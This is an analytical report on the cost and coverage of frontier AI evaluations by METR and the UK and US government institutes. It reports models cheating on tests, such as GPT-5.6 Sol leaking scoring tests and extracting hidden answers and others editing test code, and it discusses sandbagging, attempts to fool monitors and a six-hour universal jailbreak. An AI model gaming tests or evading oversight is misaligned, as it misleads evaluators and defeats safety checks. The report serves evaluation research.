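A task that the budget does not cover adds nothing to the weighted score, just as if the model had failed it. Models therefore have to become much more capable before the remaining tasks bring the score up to 57. Bova's simulation stops in 2030, so if the score would reach 57 only after that, the simulation records no detection. A plain success rate would instead overstate the model's capability, because dropping the hardest tasks raises the same model's rate from 50 percent on the full budget to 74 percent on a tenth of it.

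The logistic estimate does better because it accounts for each task's difficulty. On a tenth of the budget, a model at the threshold completes about 90 percent of the easiest tasks tested and 52 percent of the hardest. A curve fitted to those results falls to 50 percent very close to x = 20, although the testers ran nothing at that level. In the simulation, this method detected the threshold crossing on time even after large budget cuts. Bova advises evaluators to adopt it where it is appropriate, which requires them to establish each task's difficulty.

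### What the simulation assumes

The simulation favors the logistic method because Bova generated the models' results from a logistic curve and then estimated their ability by fitting the same kind of curve. He also gave every simulated model the average slope in METR's data, although he found that the slopes varied a good deal.

Real results fit the curve less well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* drops the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but elsewhere the line is close to straight. This gives Bova's method some support for longer tasks, but the data end at about 30 hours and his threshold is nearly ten times that.

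The trend he used is also out of date. His doubling time of about seven months comes from METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are around four months. The original study gives OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes. From there, a model would reach Bova's threshold in mid-2029 if the horizon doubled every seven months, or in autumn 2027 if it doubled every four.

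Faster progress makes the budget problem worse. In Bova's model, the cost of a full evaluation doubles whenever the horizon does, so it grows about 3.3-fold a year if the horizon doubles every seven months and eightfold if it doubles every four. At the faster rate, a tester who can afford a full evaluation this year and doubles the budget for next year could then pay for only a quarter of one, unless computing becomes cheaper.

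To apply a threshold, testers also need to know a model's absolute level, which is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, the estimated date of crossing a threshold would then be wrong by almost five months.

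Some corrections change the horizons in opposite directions. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its average, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent in ErnestScribbler's analysis. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the horizons of frontier models by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent.

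### The top of METR's scale in 2026

In January 2026, METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of the tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that range in May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

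The estimates had become imprecise even before that. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR, where she works, had few very long tasks and more often had to guess how long they would take people.

In the example above, a full evaluation at Bova's threshold starts with 36-hour tasks. METR's longest task took about 30 hours, so all of its tasks were too short. On the example's curve, a model at the threshold would complete a 30-hour task 92 percent of the time, and a model with half its horizon would do so 84 percent of the time. If testers ran five such tasks six times each, they would expect the two models to differ by about two successes out of 30, which a few doubtful runs could hide.

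METR had many doubtful runs when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent program. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it, and in another it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon three ways:

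| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The case is also a reason for caution about Bova's result. In Bova's simulation, a tester with a tenth of the budget still has tasks that the model often fails, and results on those tasks show where the curve bends. After discarding the runs, METR had few such tasks left and no data for several informative long tasks, much as if it had lacked the money to run them. Its logistic estimate was unreliable, with an interval that extended to more than five years of full-time work.

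METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended partly on the developer's own figures because the model exceeded the range that the independent test could measure.

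### What long tests cost

Bova's prices cover only the cost of running a model. He lists research time, testing time before release and staff budgets as costs to add later. METR needs cash for running models less than for most other things, because the major AI companies give it free computing credits, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

Long runs are still expensive at ordinary prices. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR let AI agents spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model. At $10,000 per run, running 20 long tasks six times each would cost $1.2 million per model. That is a small sum for a developer. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use inside the company in October 2026 used agents at a rate of $23,000 a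 day at list prices, which would add up to $1.2 million in less than eight weeks.

Human baselines, which are timed attempts by people, cost at least as much. METR priced skilled labour at $150 an hour in the same experiment. At that rate, one attempt at a 291-hour task costs about $44,000, and one at the hardest task in the example costs about $350,000. One attempt at each of twenty tasks spread evenly over the range would cost about $1.7 million, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. This rough estimate is a fifth of METR's spending in 2024 and a small part of the $71 million that donors have since committed.

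Money cannot shorten these attempts much, because METR wants tasks that testers cannot easily split into independent pieces. Ten people cannot finish a year's work on such a task in five weeks. But how long people take does not depend on which model is being tested, so an evaluator can collect these times years before it needs them. For long tasks, an early grant is therefore worth more than the same grant in the month before a release.

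Laboratory trials are expensive because they need many participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 870 people, nearly six times the 153 in the trial that CSIS cites. Funders can pay for the extra participants, but that would not give researchers more time before a model is released.

The staff time needed for each new model is harder to reduce. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access, choose an agent program, repair broken tasks and restart runs. Software and staff then flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs, so a model that cheats more creates more work for them. More staff could speed this up, if METR could find them, but extra computing would not.

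METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Estimating how long a task would take a person is far cheaper than paying someone to work on it for months, but it makes a model's absolute level of capability less certain, and a danger threshold depends on that level.

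Open-ended work is also harder to score, because no program can check whether a new research direction was a good choice. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America. If models could design evaluations well, they would relieve one of the main shortages in testing. For now, people have to design the hard tests and judge the answers, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

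## METR's record: which models a small evaluator tests

METR usually needs one to two weeks to run its standard tests on a new model. With a few dozen staff, it cannot do this for every important model. Its published lists show which models and companies it chose, and some of its reports show how much work each evaluation took.

### Fifteen reports on models

Between March 2023 and September 2026, METR published 15 reports on what particular models can do. It labels 12 of them partnerships, meaning that the developer was involved. Seven of these cover only OpenAI models, three cover only Anthropic models, and two cover both. METR wrote the other three reports without any company's involvement. They cover models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

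METR also reviews companies' own risk reports, tries to defeat their safeguards and investigates incidents. The *Featured Research* and *Updates* lists on its website include ten such assessments, and METR published an eleventh in November 2026. Seven of the eleven concern only Anthropic, three concern only OpenAI, and one covers four companies.

| Year | Reports on particular models | Reviews, investigations and company assessments |
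|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | 9 | 2 |
| 2026, to 20 November | 2 | 9 |

METR made the change in 2026 deliberately. In January 2025, it had published a post arguing that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release is not an adequate way to manage the risk. By mid-2026, it considered periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for detecting misaligned AI than assessments of one model at its release.

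METR tested more models in 2026 than the table shows. Kinniment and colleagues put their evaluations of public models into a single post, and METR's chart of time horizons includes models without their own reports, such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Even when METR partners with a developer, it may publish its findings months after the model's release. METR published its report on GPT-4o 86 days after OpenAI released the model, and its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 132 days after Anthropic did. It may have finished the tests and told the developers the results much earlier. METR published its reports on o1-preview and o3 on the day each model was released.

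METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it model access and free tokens, the units by which developers measure and charge for model use.

### Who is missing

METR's risk assessments cover Google and Meta only in the four-company report. METR's lists include no public report for Amazon, xAI, Microsoft or the French developer Mistral, although Amazon has worked with METR on pilot risk assessments and xAI has given it access and tokens. METR has published no separate report on a Chinese model since June 2025, although it later added at least one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, to its chart.

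One reason is that METR wants to know how fast the best models are improving. When it revised its test set in January 2026, METR did not rerun some older models because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to change the estimated trend. Skipping such models is sensible when measuring a trend, but it can miss models that are well behind the frontier and may still have crossed a danger threshold.

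METR's results also give some support for its concentration on OpenAI and Anthropic. In a data file from June 2025, METR marked 12 models as state of the art, all from those two companies. But the file contained no models from Google, Meta or xAI, so it cannot show that OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of them.

Access probably explains much of the rest. METR can test a released model without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's consent to see unreleased models, unedited reasoning or internal records. A company that never agrees can be missing from the deeper assessments, however capable its models are.

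METR also studies a narrow range of dangers, namely whether models can work autonomously, speed up AI research or undermine the tests and safeguards meant to contain them. A model that shows little ability in these areas could still help someone make a virus.

### One workday for each model

The report on DeepSeek and Qwen shows how little work METR needs to do to test a model when it has a test set ready. METR ran each of six models eight times on each of 131 tasks, or 1,048 runs per model, and accessed them through a commercial service that connects users to many developers' models. It used one agent program throughout, with slight changes for each model, and spent roughly one workday per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

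METR found 2 to 15 cheating attempts per model. Most often, the model wrote the expected answers into its solution or changed the testing code after METR had told it not to. None of these attempts earned a perfect score.

The best of the six, a DeepSeek model from May 2025, had a time horizon of about 31 minutes. That was close to the 29 minutes of a Claude model released seven months earlier, and about a third of o3's horizon in the same data. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. If that lag persists, a tester who finds a dangerous ability in a leading company's model has perhaps half a year before people can download a model that has it too. This is a rough estimate, based on one developer's models at one time.

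METR's data file lists usage costs of $4 to $291 for each of the six models. If these are totals for all the runs, a researcher's time cost more than the computing. At the highest salary METR has advertised, one workday costs about $2,000.

METR's results for these models are best read as lower bounds. METR warned that a different agent program might get much better results from them. An unreliable connection kept METR from giving one of the Qwen models a larger token budget, which might have raised that model's score. The tests were also not robust to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

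### The short test of o3 and o4-mini

METR had some of the same problems when it had the developer's help. It tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. In its report, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it did the work "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent programs. It expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores. It also acknowledged that its tests were not robust to sandbagging, and it did not think testing before release was enough by itself to manage the risk.

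OpenAI concluded that neither model reached its "High" threshold in any of the three areas it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. METR's test could offer an independent check mainly on AI self-improvement, and only a limited one because METR had so little time for elicitation.

Time was not the only limit on METR's testing. In September 2024, METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, but METR "could not confidently upper-bound" what o1-preview could do. For the full o1, METR worked with an earlier checkpoint rather than the version OpenAI released.

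### How METR stretched its effort

Since then METR has relied more on information that only the developer has. In August 2025, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning and judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. A checklist takes far less time than weeks of extra elicitation, but METR has to rely on the company's answers.

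Three months later METR could reuse that work. It had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from a model copying itself beyond human control, so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it mainly had to establish that the new model was a small improvement. It estimated the model's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no changes in design or training that mattered for those risks. A follow-up like this takes less work than starting with an unfamiliar developer, so a small evaluator has a reason to keep returning to the companies it knows.

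By June 2026 OpenAI was supplying much more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the unedited reasoning, a setup guide for OpenAI's own coding program, and updated answers about the company's internal practices. METR still could not measure the model's time horizon reliably because the model cheated so often. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

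An evaluator can also save effort by checking a developer's analysis instead of doing its own. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then reviewed a revised version. A reviewer can find gaps in an argument this way, but one who sees only the company's document cannot notice evidence the company left out.

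METR's most thorough assessment took much longer. It spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The team held about 15 interviews and submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to a METR passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

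METR's extra access also informed a disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, and could hardly have made that judgement from test scores alone.

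In eleven weeks, or 55 workdays, one person could have done the elicitation for 55 models at the pace METR worked on DeepSeek and Qwen, although running the tests and checking the results would have taken longer. By mid-October 2026, six METR employees had access to Anthropic's systems similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six is about a sixth of the 35 or so people METR had at the time of the earlier press report.

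### Four companies at once

In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tried to cover several companies without giving up depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning. They also told METR how they used AI agents in their own work, and METR sent them a questionnaire.

METR limited the study to the danger that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

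METR tested what the agents could do with six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which included hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to imitate sunlight. It assessed motive by collecting incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. These came from published reports, private reports from the companies and cheating in METR's own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. It assessed opportunity by examining how the companies monitored their agents and how well the models performed without writing out their reasoning, since a model that needs to write it out is easier to monitor. A METR researcher also spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to disable or fool the company's monitors.

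METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but could not keep a large one going against a determined effort to find it and shut it down.

The design had clear advantages for a small evaluator. METR could ask each company about the same issues and use much of the same material to test all the models. It did not have to finish before a product launch, and it could examine models that the companies had not released. Some of the work was also useful later, because OpenAI updated its answers to this questionnaire for GPT-5.6 Sol.

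Covering four companies limited the study's depth. METR's researcher tested the monitors from the inside at only one of them, so METR relied more on what the other three told it. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose. The study did not cover other leading developers or biological weapons.

The results also went out of date quickly. The study covered February and March, and METR published it on 19 May, seven weeks after that period ended. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by about a third in seven weeks. To stay current, METR would have to repeat the exercise at four or more companies several times a year. Its next exercise, from August to October, covered only Anthropic.

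### When to concentrate and when to spread

The detection formula of Bova and colleagues can help compare these choices. The following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration, and neither they nor METR has published it.

A tester has a total sensitivity of 2 to divide among four models. One of the models is past a danger threshold by a distance g, and the tester does not know for certain which one it is. If the tester gives that model a sensitivity of r, the chance of detecting the crossing is

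1 − exp(−r × g)

Suppose g is 1. If the tester puts all the effort into the right model, r is 2 and the chance of detection is 0.86. If the tester splits the effort evenly, r is 0.5 and the chance is 0.39. A tester who puts everything into one suspect, and is right with probability p, detects the crossing with probability 0.86p. Concentrating is therefore better than an even split if p is more than 0.39/0.86, or about 45 percent. A blind guess would be right 25 percent of the time, so the tester needs some evidence about which model is dangerous but need not be more than half sure.

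The answer depends heavily on how far the model is past the threshold:

| Distance past the threshold | Detection with all effort on the right model | Detection with an even split | Concentrating beats an even split if the tester is surer than | The other three should get nothing if the tester is surer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 5% | 27% | 29% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% | 45% | 71% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 78% | 78% | 99% |

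When a model has barely crossed the threshold, few tests can reveal that, and each extra unit of sensitivity helps almost as much as the one before. A tester with even a slight suspicion about one model should therefore concentrate its tests there. A modest effort will probably detect a model that is far past the threshold, and extra testing would mostly be wasted.

A tester doesn't have to choose between these extremes. The best division gives the main suspect more sensitivity than each of the other models by

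ln(p / q) / g

where q is the probability that any particular one of the others is the dangerous model. Suppose the tester is 50 percent sure of the suspect and g is 1. Each of the others then has a probability of one in six, and the suspect should get a sensitivity of 1.32 and the others 0.23 each. This raises the chance of detection to 47 percent, compared with 43 percent for full concentration and 39 percent for an even split. The gain is small, but the tester is also much less exposed to a wrong guess.

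Spreading tests across models looks better if several models have crossed the threshold. If all four are past it by 1, an even split will detect an average of 1.6 of them, while full concentration can detect at most one. This matters when each company acts only on findings about its own models.

### What the calculation leaves out

In the calculation, testing four models leaves a quarter of the effort for each. In practice, an evaluator can reuse some of its work across models. METR built its tasks and timed people on them once, and can run them on any number of models. It has also released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, for others to use.

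Elicitation is harder to share between models, because prompts and tools that suit one may not suit another. Suppose that half of the tester's sensitivity comes from ready-made tests, which take almost no effort to run on all four models, and half from elicitation, which the tester has to do separately for each model. With g at 1 again, dividing the elicitation evenly gives a 71 percent chance of detection. Spending it all on the model the tester most suspects gives 86 percent if that suspicion is right and 63 percent if it is wrong. The tester needs to be only 35 percent sure of its suspicion to concentrate the elicitation on that model, but should still run the ready-made tests on every model.

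Each partnership also requires a fixed amount of work. The evaluator has to negotiate a confidentiality agreement, set up access, learn how the company works, get its report through the company's review and protect what it learns. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information. If the fixed work for each engagement used up 0.25 of the tester's total sensitivity of 2, an even split would detect the crossing only 22 percent of the time, and concentrating would be better for anyone more than 27 percent sure.

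These costs help explain why METR runs a shared set of tests on many public models and reserves the expensive work for a few companies, where it can reuse agreements and knowledge from one model to the next. It is harder to judge whether METR has picked the right companies, because the calculation requires a probability for each model, and an evaluator knows least about developers it has never worked with. General benchmark scores can help, but companies' best internal models may be more capable than any the public can test.

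The case for skipping separate reports on open-weight models is weaker. An evaluator can test them without an agreement and, judging by the DeepSeek and Qwen report, can do a basic evaluation for perhaps a few thousand dollars per model in computing and elicitation time. Open-weight models may be less likely than the leading models to be the first past a threshold, but the calculation includes only the chance of detection, not what happens afterwards. A company can still restrict a dangerous model it has kept on its own servers, but a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model if the danger is discovered after release.

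## How the British and American government institutes choose what to test

Like METR, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart can test some models only if companies give them access. Although both are government bodies, neither can make a company hand over a model, so they choose from what companies offer them and what anyone can buy or download.

### Money and staff

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its website, it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations staff. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 models, a little over one a month since its founding in November 2023. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).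 That is nearly two years of its current funding, but the annual increase depends on how many years the money has to cover.

The £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and more than ten times what METR spent in 2024. But the institute pays much less per person. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), less than 40 percent of the highest salary METR has advertised. Many turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

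The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The American budget is only slightly more than METR spent in 2024. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, it would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

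### Which models the UK institute tests, and when

In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers have to guess this before they have the model. One clue is the amount of computing used in training, because models trained with more computing are usually more capable. The institute acknowledged that this rule could miss other systems that pose a risk. These could include a model that reaches the same ability with less computing, or a specialised one, such as the models trained on genetic sequences that researchers have used to design viruses.

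The institute tests models before release, which gives the developer a chance to fix problems before the public is exposed to them. It also tests models after release, which shows how they perform in real use and provides a baseline for judging the next one.

The institute thought it would be better still to test whenever the risk might have risen. A model still in training might pass the previous best on general benchmarks. A developer might give a released model web search or a longer memory, or let customers train it further. An outsider might publish a better agent program or a new way around the safeguards. Testers can follow outside developments and most product changes without the company's help, but they learn about progress in training only if the company tells them.

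### Which dangers it tests for

The institute's original list had four areas. Under misuse, it tests whether a model can help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also tests how models affect society (including whether they can manipulate people's beliefs), whether they can act autonomously in ways that limit human oversight, and how strong developers' safeguards are. It now also researches how to keep control of AI systems that do not share their operators' aims.

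It chose these areas because the possible harm is very large and government has special expertise in some of them, and to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere. The last two reasons matter for dividing scarce testing capacity between institutions. METR does not test for biological weapons, and few private testers could draw on knowledge of what real attackers are attempting.

Before writing tests, the institute maps the steps by which a capability could lead to real harm. This affects who the tests imitate and how much they have to cover. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, testers should use the prompts such a person would write, perhaps taken from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. The institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the rest. In the long term, it aims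 to define in advance which results would mean that a model has crossed a danger threshold.

### Cheap tests first

The institute cannot use its most expensive methods to test every model for every danger, so it proposed three tiers of testing, in which worrying or surprising results at one tier lead to testing at the next. It described this as a pilot approach and an ideal it was still working towards.

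| Tier | What testers do | When they do it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks across many areas | At the start | A few days, or 1 to 2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some work by outside specialists | When light tests suggest an advance on the previous best model in a worrying area | 1 to 2 weeks |
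| Elevated | Full testing by specialists, sometimes with controlled trials on people | After a large jump in ability or worrying results from the standard tier | Several weeks |

An invented example shows how such a scheme can save testing capacity but miss dangerous models. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year and two of them are dangerous. A light test takes 1 unit of capacity and a deep test takes 10. The light test wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless models, and the deep test detects 95 percent of the dangerous models it is used on.

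| Approach | Cost | Dangerous models found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Deep tests on all 20 | 200 | 1.9 |
| Deep tests on 10 chosen at random | 100 | 0.95 |
| Cheap tests on all, deep tests on those flagged, if the cheap test flags 80% of dangerous models | 54 | 1.52 |
| The same, if the cheap test flags 50% of dangerous models | 48 | 0.95 |

With a good cheap test, tiered testing finds four-fifths as many dangerous models as deep testing of everything, at about a quarter of the cost. With a poor one, it finds no more than deep tests on ten models picked at random, although it still costs half as much. The deep tests cannot make up for this, because testers never run them on a model that the cheap test has cleared. (The example assumes that the two tests miss independently. If a model underperforms on both, deep testing would not have caught it either, and less is lost by skipping it.)

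One open scientific question on the institute's list is how far results from cheap tests can stand in for results from expensive ones. The answer now looks discouraging in cybersecurity. The institute warned in a July 2026 research briefing that cheaper evaluations can understate what a model can do, and that the most informative ones may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It wants readers of any cyber result to consider how much computing the testers used to get it.

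Testers can compensate by flagging models on weaker evidence. In the example, doubling the share of harmless models flagged would add 18 units to the cost, which is worth spending if it catches many more of the dangerous ones. A tester with a budget of 100 could also spend some of what is left on deep tests of a few models that the cheap test had cleared. Comparing each model's two results would show how much the cheap test understates ability, even if the model is harmless.

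Time is also a constraint, because running the three tiers one after another would take at least a month. Kasten described 10 to 14 days' notice as common, which is enough for light tests and perhaps some standard ones. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version of the model, which raises the usual problem of establishing that the two versions are similar enough.

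It also saves time by finishing as much work as it can before the model arrives. Staff design the tests, decide how to score them, and draft the report, including the kinds of claims they expect to make. Reviewers approve all this in advance. Once testers have the model, they adjust prompts and tools to suit it, run the tests and fill in the results. Preparing this way makes it harder to choose a convenient way of analysing the results after seeing them.

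### GPT-5.5: depth on one model

In April 2026, the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with far more than automated questions. It judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could also complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. It was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos at attacks of this kind, or slightly less.

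Unlike separate tasks, a long simulation can show when a small improvement on individual steps, which testers might easily dismiss, turns a model that usually fails an attack into one that usually completes it. If a model succeeded at each step 95 percent of the time and could not retry, it would complete all 32 steps only 19 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it would finish 72 percent of the time. A real agent can often retry a failed step, so it may usually complete the attack even with a lower success rate per step.

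The institute then attacked the safeguards. Its specialists needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's refusals across a range of dangerous requests. The New York Times watched the same team attack a chatbot that the newspaper agreed not to name. At first the chatbot refused to give instructions for making anthrax. The team used a program to send it thousands of variations of the request until the chatbot produced a recipe.

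OpenAI's release decision depended heavily on the safeguards. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, but OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on the model to refuse dangerous cyber requests from anyone the company had not vetted. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it brought in had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The UK institute could not test that version properly.

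### Who decides what a result means

In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim objected that the public had only OpenAI's assurance that GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards would hold. Government testers could not verify the final version, and OpenAI had no obligation to act on what they found. Anthropic could have done the same with its own model. Hashim allowed that the safeguards might hold and did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, but he concluded that no developer should make the final decision on a release with such consequences.

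OpenAI's assurances cover the safeguards but not who should make the decision. Since then, US government policy has left that decision with the companies. President Trump signed an order on 2 June that set up voluntary government access to new models, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly rules out using this arrangement for compulsory licences or permits.

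The limits of testing are a reasonable argument against giving testers a veto. The UK institute wrote in its early account that the science was too immature for independent tests to certify a system as safe. A regulator that approved models because they passed such tests might give false confidence, but if it required proof of safety, it could never approve any model.

That argument is much weaker in the case of GPT-5.5. The institute had found a specific fault, and the developer claimed to have fixed it. Testers could have checked the fix without certifying that the model was safe in general. The original search took six hours, so another attempt would probably have taken days at most. A rule giving testers a short time to check fixes before release would have dealt with much of Hashim's complaint, without settling whether governments should license models.

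### The American institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department, to write standards for new models and test those models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. That November, the US and UK institutes published their first joint evaluation.

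In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on national security risks, including those from foreign AI systems. That September CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found them less capable than leading American models and much more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. CAISI could test the models without DeepSeek's cooperation because they were open-weight. Such evaluations can also inform decisions about which models the government uses. In October 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, introduced a bill that would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices.

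The June 2026 order told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the companies could include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the main concern is models that are good at cyberattacks. Thirty days would be more than private evaluators usually get, and long enough for the UK institute's light and standard tiers.

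Outsiders know little about how the American government uses that time. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework on 3 August but disclosed neither the document nor the measures for judging models. The White House had still not released the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The UK institute's reasons for choosing models are public, though now somewhat old, whereas nobody outside the American system can check whether its testers choose well.

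The institute has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since then. By August the institute had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

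By October the institute had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and three of its senior officials were due to move to the White House. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen, and as long as the institute publishes nothing, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had changed a finding.

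### Letting a company test on the government's behalf

In February 2025 the American institute tried another way to add capacity, authorising Scale AI, a San Francisco company, to assess models on its behalf. Scale was the first outside evaluator to have that role. The institute and Scale's research laboratory would develop the tests together, and Scale would run them. A developer of any size could volunteer a model, have it tested once, and choose whether to share the results with the network of government institutes.

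Scale AI argued that without such arrangements, governments would have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive, and would still be unlikely to meet demand. A budget of $10 million lends this argument some support. The arrangement would also let small developers have their models tested, whereas the institute's own agreements had been with large developers.

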